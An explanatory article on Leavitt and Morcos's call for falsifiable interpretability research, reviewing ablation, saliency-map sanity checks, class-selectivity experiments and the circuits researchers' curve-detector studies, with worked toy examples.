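# Leavitt and Morcos's call for falsifiable interpretability research

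## The paper and its standard for a testable claim

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* is a position paper that Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos posted online on 22 October 2020, while working at Facebook AI Research. Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes and why it gives the outputs it does. Leavitt and Morcos argue that the field relies too much on pictures and intuition, and that this has sometimes led researchers to false conclusions. They want researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute.

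The paper also appeared at ML-Retrospectives, Surveys & Meta-Analyses, an online workshop held on 11 December 2020 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to NeurIPS (2020), the workshop was meant for stepping back from the large volume of publications and judging how much progress a subfield had made. The workshop version lists the two names in the opposite order, as equal contributors. Both researchers had already run experiments on single neurons. Morcos and three other researchers had studied how much trained networks depend on individual neurons, in work publicized by DeepMind (2018). Facebook AI promoted the 2020 paper together with two of the pair's studies of neurons that respond more strongly to one class of images, as Synced reported in *Facebook AI Says Class Selectivity In Neurons May Impair DNN Performance* (2020).

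### Basic terms

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units, also called neurons. For a given input, each unit produces a number called its activation. (In image networks, a unit often produces one number for each position in the image.) A layer with 500 units can turn a photograph into 500 numbers, the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, such as equal parts of unit 3 and unit 8, or in the simplest case a single unit. When a unit or direction responds to some property of the input, such as a curve, researchers call the property a feature and the unit or direction selective for it.

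Ablating a unit or direction means switching it off, usually by setting its activation to zero, to see how the network's behaviour changes. A saliency map marks the parts of an input said to matter most for the output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes the usual method, which is to compute how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for the correct class, then highlight the pixels with the largest effect. In feature visualization, the researcher picks a unit and has a computer adjust an image until that unit responds as strongly as possible.

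A claim is falsifiable if a possible result, specified in advance, would show it to be wrong. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and the workshop version of the paper opens with his warning that confirming cases mean little unless one has looked hard for refutations.

### Where intuition misleads

In the workshop version of *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos identify two assumptions that they think researchers too often leave unchecked. The first is that an interpretability method reflects meaningful properties of the network, and the second is that the example it is applied to is representative. For instance, if a saliency map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, a researcher might conclude that the network recognizes cats by their ears. But the map might only trace the edges in the photograph, and what holds for this cat might not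 hold for cats in general.

Leavitt and Morcos illustrate unchecked intuition with an example from statistics. In one dimension, the Gaussian distribution is a bell curve, with about two thirds of samples within one standard deviation of the centre. In two dimensions it looks like a rounded hill. In 10,000 dimensions, almost no samples are near the centre, although it seems natural to expect most of them to be there. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of the squared coordinates. In a standard Gaussian each square averages 1, so in *d* dimensions the squared distance averages *d* and the distance is about √*d*, which is 100 for 10,000 dimensions.

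Nearly every sample lies close to that distance. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give an upper bound of exp(−*d*ε²/8) on the probability that the squared distance exceeds *d* by more than a fraction ε. With *d* = 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the bound is less than four in a million. The samples form a thin shell, which Morcos and Leavitt compare to a soap bubble. The density is still highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that samples hardly ever fall there.

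This matters for feature visualization because the highest-scoring input can look nothing like a typical one. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from a blog post by Ferenc Huszár about a hypothetical neuron that responds to images of random noise. A method that searches for the neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain gray square, although the images that activate the neuron in practice look like television static. Someone who saw only the gray square would misunderstand the neuron, even though the search had worked as designed.

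### Five impediments, four recommendations

Morcos and Leavitt list five impediments to sound interpretability research:

- Researchers put too little emphasis on clear, specific hypotheses that a result could contradict. Morcos and Leavitt call this the primary impediment.
- They often fail to verify that the property a method measures matters to how the network works.
- Visualizations are abundant and seductive. A striking picture can give viewers a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful.
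- Too little of the work is quantitative. Nobody can inspect enough pictures by eye to cover all the relevant models, settings and inputs, and a researcher who tries may cherry-pick, or see in the pictures what they expected to see.
- Many studies offer explanations meant for people without running controlled experiments to find out whether the explanations help anyone.

Leavitt and Morcos list only four impediments in the paper's conclusion, omitting the lack of falsifiable hypotheses, which they call the primary one. This looks like an editing slip. Morcos (2021) again listed five in a tutorial talk the following June, also titled *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*.

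One of the paper's four recommendations is that researchers make and test specific, falsifiable hypotheses, preferably about causes. An example would be that disturbing a particular part of the representation should change a particular part of the output. Leavitt and Morcos consider work by David Bau and colleagues on image-generating networks a good example of this approach. Bau's team found sets of units that controlled whether windows or people appeared in the images, which is a stronger result than showing that some units are active when windows appear.

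Leavitt and Morcos also advise researchers to be wary of visualizations, and more so the more intuitive they feel. Examples should come with a baseline for comparison or some indication of where they fall in the whole distribution. They also recommend quantification, warning that "an unquantifiable hypothesis risks being an unfalsifiable hypothesis." Their last recommendation is that any method meant to inform people should be tested on people. They cover unverified methods under their advice on hypotheses rather than in a separate recommendation, since testing a prediction also checks the method that produced it, provided the researcher can tell whether a result comes from the network or from the method.

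Leavitt and Morcos consider intuition essential for building understanding, and they would always choose an intuitive method over an unintuitive one of equal merit. They also accept interpretability methods that only suggest a hypothesis, as long as someone then tests it by other means.

Leavitt and Morcos present their framework as a collection of best practices, without claiming that it is new, and credit earlier calls for rigour, two of them in interpretability. Lipton complained that papers asserted interpretability without defining it, which gave their claims a "quasi-scientific" character, and warned that explanations produced after the fact could be plausible but misleading. Lipton also wrote that people could contest an automated decision only if the explanation for it rested on falsifiable propositions.

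Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that evaluation largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it." They proposed three ways to evaluate an explanation. Experts can use it in their real work, such as diagnosing patients. Ordinary people can use it in a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will output. Without human subjects, researchers can measure a formal proxy for interpretability, ideally one that earlier human experiments have validated. The recommendation to test on people follows directly from this scheme.

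Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim had mostly asked what interpretability is and what it is for. Leavitt and Morcos ask how researchers should do interpretability research, and draw their answers from methods whose problems had emerged since that earlier work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still uses Leavitt and Morcos's scale of weak and strong hypotheses to grade newer methods.

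### One hypothesis in four versions

To show what a better hypothesis looks like, Morcos and Leavitt take one idea about feature-selective neurons and strengthen it in steps.

The "very weak" version is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN, or deep neural network, is one with many layers). No experiment could count against this, because nobody has specified what it means to be a foundation.

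The "weak" version predicts that if feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons, so a result could now contradict it. But the prediction is a poor test, because such neurons might exist without doing anything useful, and some would turn up by chance. Morcos later added that even failing to find them would be weak evidence against the hypothesis, since the researcher may have used the wrong method.

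The "average" version replaces "important" with "necessary" and specifies an experiment. If feature selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy (the share of new examples that the network gets right), then ablating feature-selective neurons should lower that accuracy. This causal claim is falsifiable, but in the talk Morcos pointed out that this version includes no alternative explanation and no baseline. If ablating any neuron lowers accuracy, whether or not the neuron is selective, it is unclear whether the drop supports the hypothesis.

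The "strong" version fills both gaps by comparing two competing predictions. If selectivity in single neurons is what matters, ablating curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on images that contain curves, such as images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies more on selectivity spread across neurons, zeroing a curve-selective direction that combines several units should also cause a proportional loss, and it should be larger than the baseline loss from ablating single units. The only drawback Morcos listed for this version was that it is verbose.

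### A network with two units

A toy example shows why the last step is worth including. A layer has two units, each with an activation of 1 when the image contains a curve and 0 otherwise. The network classifies an image as containing a curve if the average of the two activations exceeds 0.4. Removing the direction that the units share means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. On an image with a curve, the activations are (1, 1), which lie entirely along that direction, so the subtraction leaves (0, 0).

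| Image | Intervention | Activations | Average | Reports a curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | None | 1, 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Curve | Ablate one unit | 0, 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Curve | Remove the shared direction | 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| Curve | Ablate both units | 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| No curve | Set one unit to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

A researcher testing the "average" version would ablate each unit in turn, see no loss of accuracy, and wrongly conclude that curve selectivity is unnecessary, even though the network has no other information to use. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that when several neurons carry copies of the same critical property, ablating any one of them has little effect, so the property looks unimportant. The "strong" version avoids this mistake because it also calls for removing the shared direction, which makes the report fail.

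The example also shows a weakness in the "strong" version. Each of the two units is a perfect curve detector by itself, and ablating both does exactly as much damage as removing the direction. But the "strong" version compares removing the direction with ablating only one unit. Removing the direction causes the larger loss, which by its rules means that the network relies more on selectivity across neurons than on selectivity within them. This comparison cannot distinguish a signal that no single unit holds from one that the network stores twice. A fairer baseline would ablate single units in groups.

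Accuracy can also miss changes. Ablating one unit halves the average, from 1 to 0.5, but leaves the yes-or-no report the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, warns against relying on all-or-nothing measures and recommends including at least one continuous measure. The predicted proportional loss would be easier to test on the average than on the report.

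*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a network, with no guarantee that it represents a neutral state. A popular alternative, mean ablation, replaces an activation with its average over some set of inputs. If half of all images contain curves, each unit in the toy network averages 0.5. Replacing both activations with 0.5 gives an average of 0.5, still above the threshold, so the network reports curves in every image, including those that have none. The "strong" version looks for damage on images that contain the feature, so it would not find any.

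### Necessity and sufficiency

Leavitt and Morcos say that the "strong" version separates necessity from sufficiency. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own. But both of the proposed experiments remove something and look for a loss, so both test necessity. Elsewhere in the paper, Leavitt and Morcos say that ablating single neurons cannot show whether class selectivity, a neuron's preference for one class of images, is sufficient for good performance. In the 2021 talk, Morcos did not include separating necessity from sufficiency when listing the merits of the "strong" version.

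Each unit in the toy network is sufficient but not necessary. The network still reports a curve if either unit is lost. On an image with no curve, setting one unit to 1 raises the average to 0.5, and the network reports a curve. The "strong" version would not reveal that each unit is sufficient, because neither of its experiments adds a signal where there was none. This difference between sufficiency and necessity is not unique to the toy network. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) contains a theorem that, in the setting it analyses, the two properties depend on generally unrelated quantities. Neither property limits the other without further assumptions, and redundancy is what makes a component sufficient without being necessary.

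Researchers can test sufficiency with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, copying activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted input shows whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction shows whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Ablation can also test sufficiency. In *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of proteins, the researchers zeroed every component except the few they thought responsible and checked whether those few could reproduce the behaviour.

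Ablation is also a limited test of necessity. As Leavitt and Morcos point out, it shows only what happens when a neuron is removed from a network that was trained with it. A network that never learned selective neurons might perform just as well, and finding out requires training one. The "strong" version therefore tests what one trained network depends on. To test sufficiency too, a researcher could add a third prediction, that activating the curve direction on images without curves should make the network's output indicate curves.

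## The evidence from saliency maps and single neurons

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos support their argument with two case studies, on saliency maps and on single neurons.

### Randomizing the network

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

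In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new maps with the original. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could only memorize these labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot explain how the network connects images with labels.

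Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which is the usual method that Lipton described, and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from GradCAM and Guided Backprop. The maps from the two failed methods stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no network or training data.

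For some other methods, the results depended on how the maps were compared. One of these methods multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value, and another, integrated gradients, does something similar. Both methods' maps of a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's shape after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. The maps also ranked the pixels in a similar order of importance to the original maps, as long as the comparison ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When the comparison included these signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird's shape stayed visible because of the multiplication. A black pixel has the value zero, so the product is zero whatever the gradient is, and the map still resembles the picture even when the gradient is noise.

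Leavitt and Morcos summarize these results too broadly when they write that many of the methods produced nearly identical maps after complete randomization. This is true of Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, but not of the plain gradient or GradCAM. The mixed cases still support their warning about visualizations, since a simple correlation revealed a change that a viewer would have missed.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. A method that produced meaningless noise from the weights would pass too. Researchers still use the test and sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new image classifier changed a lot when its weights were randomized, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees," which the test cannot establish.

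### Sensitivity and invariance

Leavitt and Morcos also cite tests of whether saliency maps assign importance to the right parts of the input. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) proposed a requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the network's output differs too, the map should assign that feature some importance. It should assign none to a feature that the output does not depend on. Many methods failed this requirement.

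A one-variable example shows how the plain gradient can fail. Suppose a network's output equals its input *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1. Raising *x* from a baseline of 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, so the method gives *x* no importance. Sundararajan's team designed integrated gradients to avoid this problem. The method averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, which gives 0.5 here, and multiplies by the distance of 2 to get 1, the full change in output.

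The plain gradient passes the randomization tests but fails on sensitivity, while integrated gradients meets the sensitivity requirement but gets mixed results under randomization. Leavitt and Morcos note that researchers who found flaws in saliency methods sometimes designed better ones, in which others then found new flaws. They think this shows the importance of iteration and replication.

Sundararajan's team also required that two networks with identical outputs get identical maps, however differently they compute those outputs. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to changes to the input that don't affect the prediction. For instance, a network that computes 2*x* outputs 6 for an input of 3. If we add 1 to every input and have the network subtract 2 at the end, the output is still 6, but the gradient multiplied by the input goes from 2 × 3 = 6 to 2 × 4 =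 8. Kindermans's team found that many methods had this kind of problem.

### Whether the maps help people

Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) studied a network that answers questions about images. They found that showing people saliency maps for the image, the words of the question or both did not help them predict the network's behaviour. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped people only slightly to predict a network's output on new images.

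Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the maps may fail to help because they look meaningful but have little to do with the network. That is possible, but even an accurate map might not help. A map that correctly highlights a dog's head shows which pixels are important, but not whether the network will answer "terrier" or "spaniel." The human studies are therefore stronger evidence that the maps don't help people predict the network's answers than that the maps are inaccurate.

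### Class selectivity and ablation

The second case study concerns neurons that seem to stand for something a person can name, such as cat faces. One way to study such neurons is to measure their class selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this index:

class selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and *r* is its mean activation for all the other classes. Activations are never negative in these networks, so the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. A unit with *m* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1 scores 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8.

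Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time to test whether removing more selective units did more damage. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 1 would mean that removing a more selective unit always did more damage. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others. The researchers concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance, and that selectivity might even be harmful.

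They also found that networks forced to memorize random labels were more sensitive to ablation than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images were less sensitive to ablation than the five that did worst. Networks that generalized better seemed to depend less on individual directions.

However, removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average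 by just 0.06 points.

For more than half of the units in the same layer as the bed unit, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, each a mixture of many units, and this did less damage to particular classes than ablating single units. So single units had a special role in this network, at least compared with random mixtures.

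Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked neurons by information-based measures, including one similar to the class selectivity index, and removed many of them in succession. The rankings were a poor guide to which neurons mattered across a whole network, but within a single layer, removing high-ranking neurons generally did more harm than removing low-ranking ones.

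This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four, the more selective neurons seem less important. This pattern arises because neurons in late layers tend to be both more selective and more redundant.

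Mixing layers cannot explain everything that Morcos and colleagues found, because they also checked each layer separately. In their convolutional networks, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and late layers showed no relationship. Amjad and colleagues also used simpler, fully connected networks, and their positive result was weaker with batch normalization, a training technique that Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks.

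### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation cannot show whether networks need to learn selective neurons in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures its classification errors. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

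They averaged selectivity within each layer and then across layers, leaving out the output layer because classification requires it to be class-selective. When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces it. With α = −1, for example, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. When α is positive, training rewards selectivity.

Leavitt and Morcos tried this on the 18-layer network ResNet18, using a reduced version of ImageNet and 20 training runs for each setting. Without the extra term, mean selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, about a third of its normal level, and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Reducing selectivity below about 0.10 increasingly hurt accuracy. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a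 factor of about 20 and lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy.

Rewarding selectivity hurt performance at every strength they tried. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy collapsed to about 25%.

The penalty might have shifted selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew. But it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the network could still have highly class-selective combinations near the output.

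The experiment gives good evidence that image classifiers can do without most of the class selectivity their neurons normally learn. It also shows that high selectivity is not sufficient for good performance. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that they tested only convolutional networks trained to classify images.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Morcos and Leavitt, later qualified the conclusion that selectivity is unnecessary. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they tracked selectivity in a 50-layer network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

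Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty on selectivity, α = −20, to the early and middle layers only. Accuracy suffered throughout training if the penalty started at the beginning, but was almost normal if it started after one epoch or later. They concluded that the network needs selective neurons briefly at the start and that these neurons are mostly leftovers afterwards. But a penalty this strong may also disrupt a newly initialized network in other ways, and with α = −1, starting at the beginning made little difference. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last group of layers, where the penalty did not apply, did more harm than removing random ones.

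### Neurons in language models

The results for language are harder to compare, because the researchers were testing different things. Alec Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a language model on Amazon reviews and found a "sentiment neuron" that predicted whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained simple classifiers to detect sentiment from the model's neurons. On one set of movie reviews, a classifier using all the neurons was 91.76% accurate. Without the sentiment neuron, accuracy was 91.87%, and with only that neuron it was 88.52%. Classifiers using 100 randomly chosen neurons were usually more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone.

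Leavitt and Morcos cite this as evidence that the neuron matters little to the network. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, rather than switching the neuron off inside the language model. Their result shows that other neurons also carry information about sentiment, but not whether the model uses the sentiment neuron to predict text. It is still remarkable that a single neuron comes within about three points of the whole set. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment in a range of large language models, and that interventions show that this direction is causally relevant. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's suggestion to look at patterns across neurons.

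Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, found that some neurons in translation models matter a great deal. Removing the top 50 neurons in one ranking, or 2.5% of the total, lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality on a scale of 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only half a point. This ranking measured how closely each neuron's activity matched that of a neuron in another, separately trained model, not how selective the neuron was for anything a person could name. Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by how well they indicated grammatical or semantic categories. Removing the top neurons in that ranking hurt translation more than removing the bottom ones, but less than removing the top neurons in the first ranking. Selectivity for linguistic features was therefore some guide to a neuron's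 importance, but a weaker one than similarity across models.

### Class detectors and feature detectors

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring," and treat the results as a warning against focusing on the properties of single neurons in general. That warning is broader than most of their evidence, which concerns neurons that prefer a class, such as cats. Their example of how to strengthen a hypothesis, by contrast, concerns neurons that detect a feature, such as curves.

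The class selectivity index can be low for a perfect feature detector. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 when an image contains a curve and 0 otherwise. If curves appear in 50% of images from the class that activates it most and 40% of images from other classes, its mean activations are 0.5 and 0.4. Its class selectivity is then 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, although it detects curves perfectly. If we apply the same formula to images with and without curves, the means are 1 and 0, and the index is 1, its maximum.

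A layer made entirely of such detectors would have a mean class selectivity of 0.11, just below the 0.12 at which ResNet18 performed as well as it did without a penalty. The penalty therefore does not rule out a network full of excellent feature detectors.

Even a unit with a class selectivity of zero can be useful. Amjad and colleagues describe two neurons that each carry no information about the class but together determine it completely. For example, suppose one unit detects curves and the other detects the colour red, and each feature appears in half of the images in each class. If images in the first class always have exactly one of the two features, and images in the second class have both or neither, each unit has a selectivity of zero, but the network can classify every image by combining them.

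None of this proves that feature detectors matter, since a network could contain a perfect curve detector and not use it. But evidence about class selectivity does not show whether they matter either. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2018, writing that they had not measured feature selectivity and did not know whether their results would extend to it.

Some of the studies that Leavitt and Morcos cite suggest that feature detectors matter. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, they mention Jumpei Ukita's (2018) finding that removing the neurons most selective for edges at a particular angle reduced accuracy more than removing the least selective ones. Amjad and colleagues add that the harm came from the early layers, with little overall effect in deeper ones. Zhou's bed unit is arguably also a feature detector, because beds are objects and the network's classes are places. The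 loss of accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels is close to what the "strong" hypothesis predicts for curve neurons and images of round objects.

GAN dissection, David Bau and colleagues' study of image-generating networks called generative adversarial networks (GANs), also gives causal evidence about features. But Bau's team manipulated sets of units, so the result is weaker evidence about how much any single neuron matters.

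## How circuits researchers answer the criticism

When Leavitt and Morcos published their criticism, a group at OpenAI was already arguing that claims about a network's internal workings could meet a scientific standard. The group worked in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. Seven months earlier, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had proposed studying networks through circuits. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, usually a small part of the network. *Zoom In* cited the 2018 ablation study by Morcos and colleagues among the work of sceptics who doubted that meaningful neurons existed or mattered.

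Two later works developed the defence. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues rebuilt one circuit by hand. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that a young science needs observations that nobody can yet quantify.

Circuits researchers don't seem to have published a reply that names Leavitt and Morcos, so these works answer the criticism but not the paper itself. The closest thing to a direct response is a 2026 remark by Lee and colleagues. They think causal and mechanistic studies come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard because they more often state weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses.

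### What the paper says about circuits

Leavitt and Morcos cite *Zoom In* as a proposal to use the selectivity of single units as a building block for understanding networks. They also list it among works whose claims are based only on visualization or qualitative properties. They do not examine any particular circuit.

The description fits the examples in *Zoom In* better than it fits the theory. Most of the examples are single neurons, and Olah and colleagues write that thousands of hours of study convinced them that the typical neuron is understandable. But they define a feature as a direction, which can combine many neurons, so the curve direction in Leavitt and Morcos's "strong" hypothesis is also a feature. If removing that direction did more damage than removing any single curve neuron, the result would count against the importance of single neurons but not against the theory of features.

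The first of three general claims in *Zoom In* is that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks." This is hardly easier to refute than the "very weak" hypothesis that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function, because a researcher can always try another set of directions if one makes no sense. Olah and colleagues call their general claims speculative and compare them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They say statements about particular circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change.

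### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Olah and colleagues also admit that many neurons respond to more than one thing, and they call these neurons polysemantic. In InceptionV1, they found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret separately.

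One cause seems to be what circuits researchers call superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several neurons that mainly do something else. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes to several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

A small example shows how a network could still recover the signal. Suppose one neuron responds to poodles and cars, and another to terriers and cars. A poodle gives activations of (1, 0), a terrier (0, 1) and a car (1, 1), so two neurons carry three features. A later neuron that adds the two activations, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero outputs 1 for a car and 0 for either dog. This fails on a photograph with both a poodle and a terrier, which also gives (1, 1), so the arrangement works only if the features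 rarely appear together.

Superposition makes ablation harder to interpret. Switching off the first neuron in the example disrupts recognition of both poodles and cars, so researchers learn little about either feature alone. Leavitt and Morcos reach a similar conclusion through a different argument, recommending that researchers study representations spread across neurons. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers would find a way to "unfold" polysemantic neurons into pure features. Gorton (2024) later tried this on InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Gorton found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

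### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The main example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Each could have failed:

| Argument | What the researchers did | What would have counted against them |
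|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Adjusted an image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible | An image of something other than a curve |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that activate the neuron | Strong responses without curves |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | Equally strong responses to straight lines or sharp corners |
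| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that activate one neuron | No other neuron in the family taking over |
| Feature implementation | Read the weights leading into the neuron | Weights that do not amount to a way of detecting curves |
| Feature use | Checked which later neurons depend on it | Later neurons that have nothing to do with curves |
| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand to match the explanation | Hand-built neurons that respond differently |

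The most distinctive argument is based on how the neuron is implemented. A curve detector receives input from smaller, simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, each through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. If an earlier detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights in its grid form a curve, so the later neuron responds when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights. Researchers can use this account to make predictions of the kind Olah and colleagues describe. For example, deleting the negative weights should make the neuron respond more to curves with the opposite orientation.

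The researchers acknowledge that their arguments do not rule out that a neuron also responds to some rare second stimulus, and that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. They also say that feature visualization "establishes a causal link," because everything in the resulting image is there to make the neuron respond more. That link runs from the image to the neuron, while Leavitt and Morcos ask for hypotheses about how the neuron affects what the network does. Only the argument from feature use addresses that effect, and it relies on reading the network's connections, without measuring any change in the output.

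### Measuring one neuron

Later in 2020, the circuits researchers published a much longer study of ten curve detectors in the same layer. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They distinguished several things that "this neuron detects curves" might mean, including that it responds to curves themselves and not to something correlated with them, that it responds to many kinds of curve, and that it has no other important function.

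To compare one neuron's responses with human judgement, the circuits researcher Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to them. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The images came from the whole range of activations, so the test wasn't limited to the images that activate the neuron most. When the neuron responded strongly, the image almost always contained a curve near its preferred orientation.

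However, the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Many of the images that activated it weakly did not seem to contain a curve, and most of the images labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and to how rarely clear curves occur.

Circuits researchers weighted each of a curve neuron's activations by its size to estimate how much it contributes to the neuron's average activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in 1% of cases and an activation of 1 in another 10%. The weak responses are ten times as common, but each group adds 0.1 to the average. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the curve neuron's average activation.

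That leaves 45% for everything else, which is a lot for a neuron that supposedly has one function. The researchers suggested that this remainder came from labelling errors and noisy images. Their pictures of what had driven the neuron in particular cases often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and they called the neuron a superhuman curve detector in such cases. They may be right, but this is a risky way to defend a hypothesis, because it counts disagreements between the neuron and the human label against the label. The pictures also combined the preferred images of earlier neurons, many of which detect lines and small curves, so they might show curves too readily. More labellers, with no stake in the answer, would have made the test stronger.

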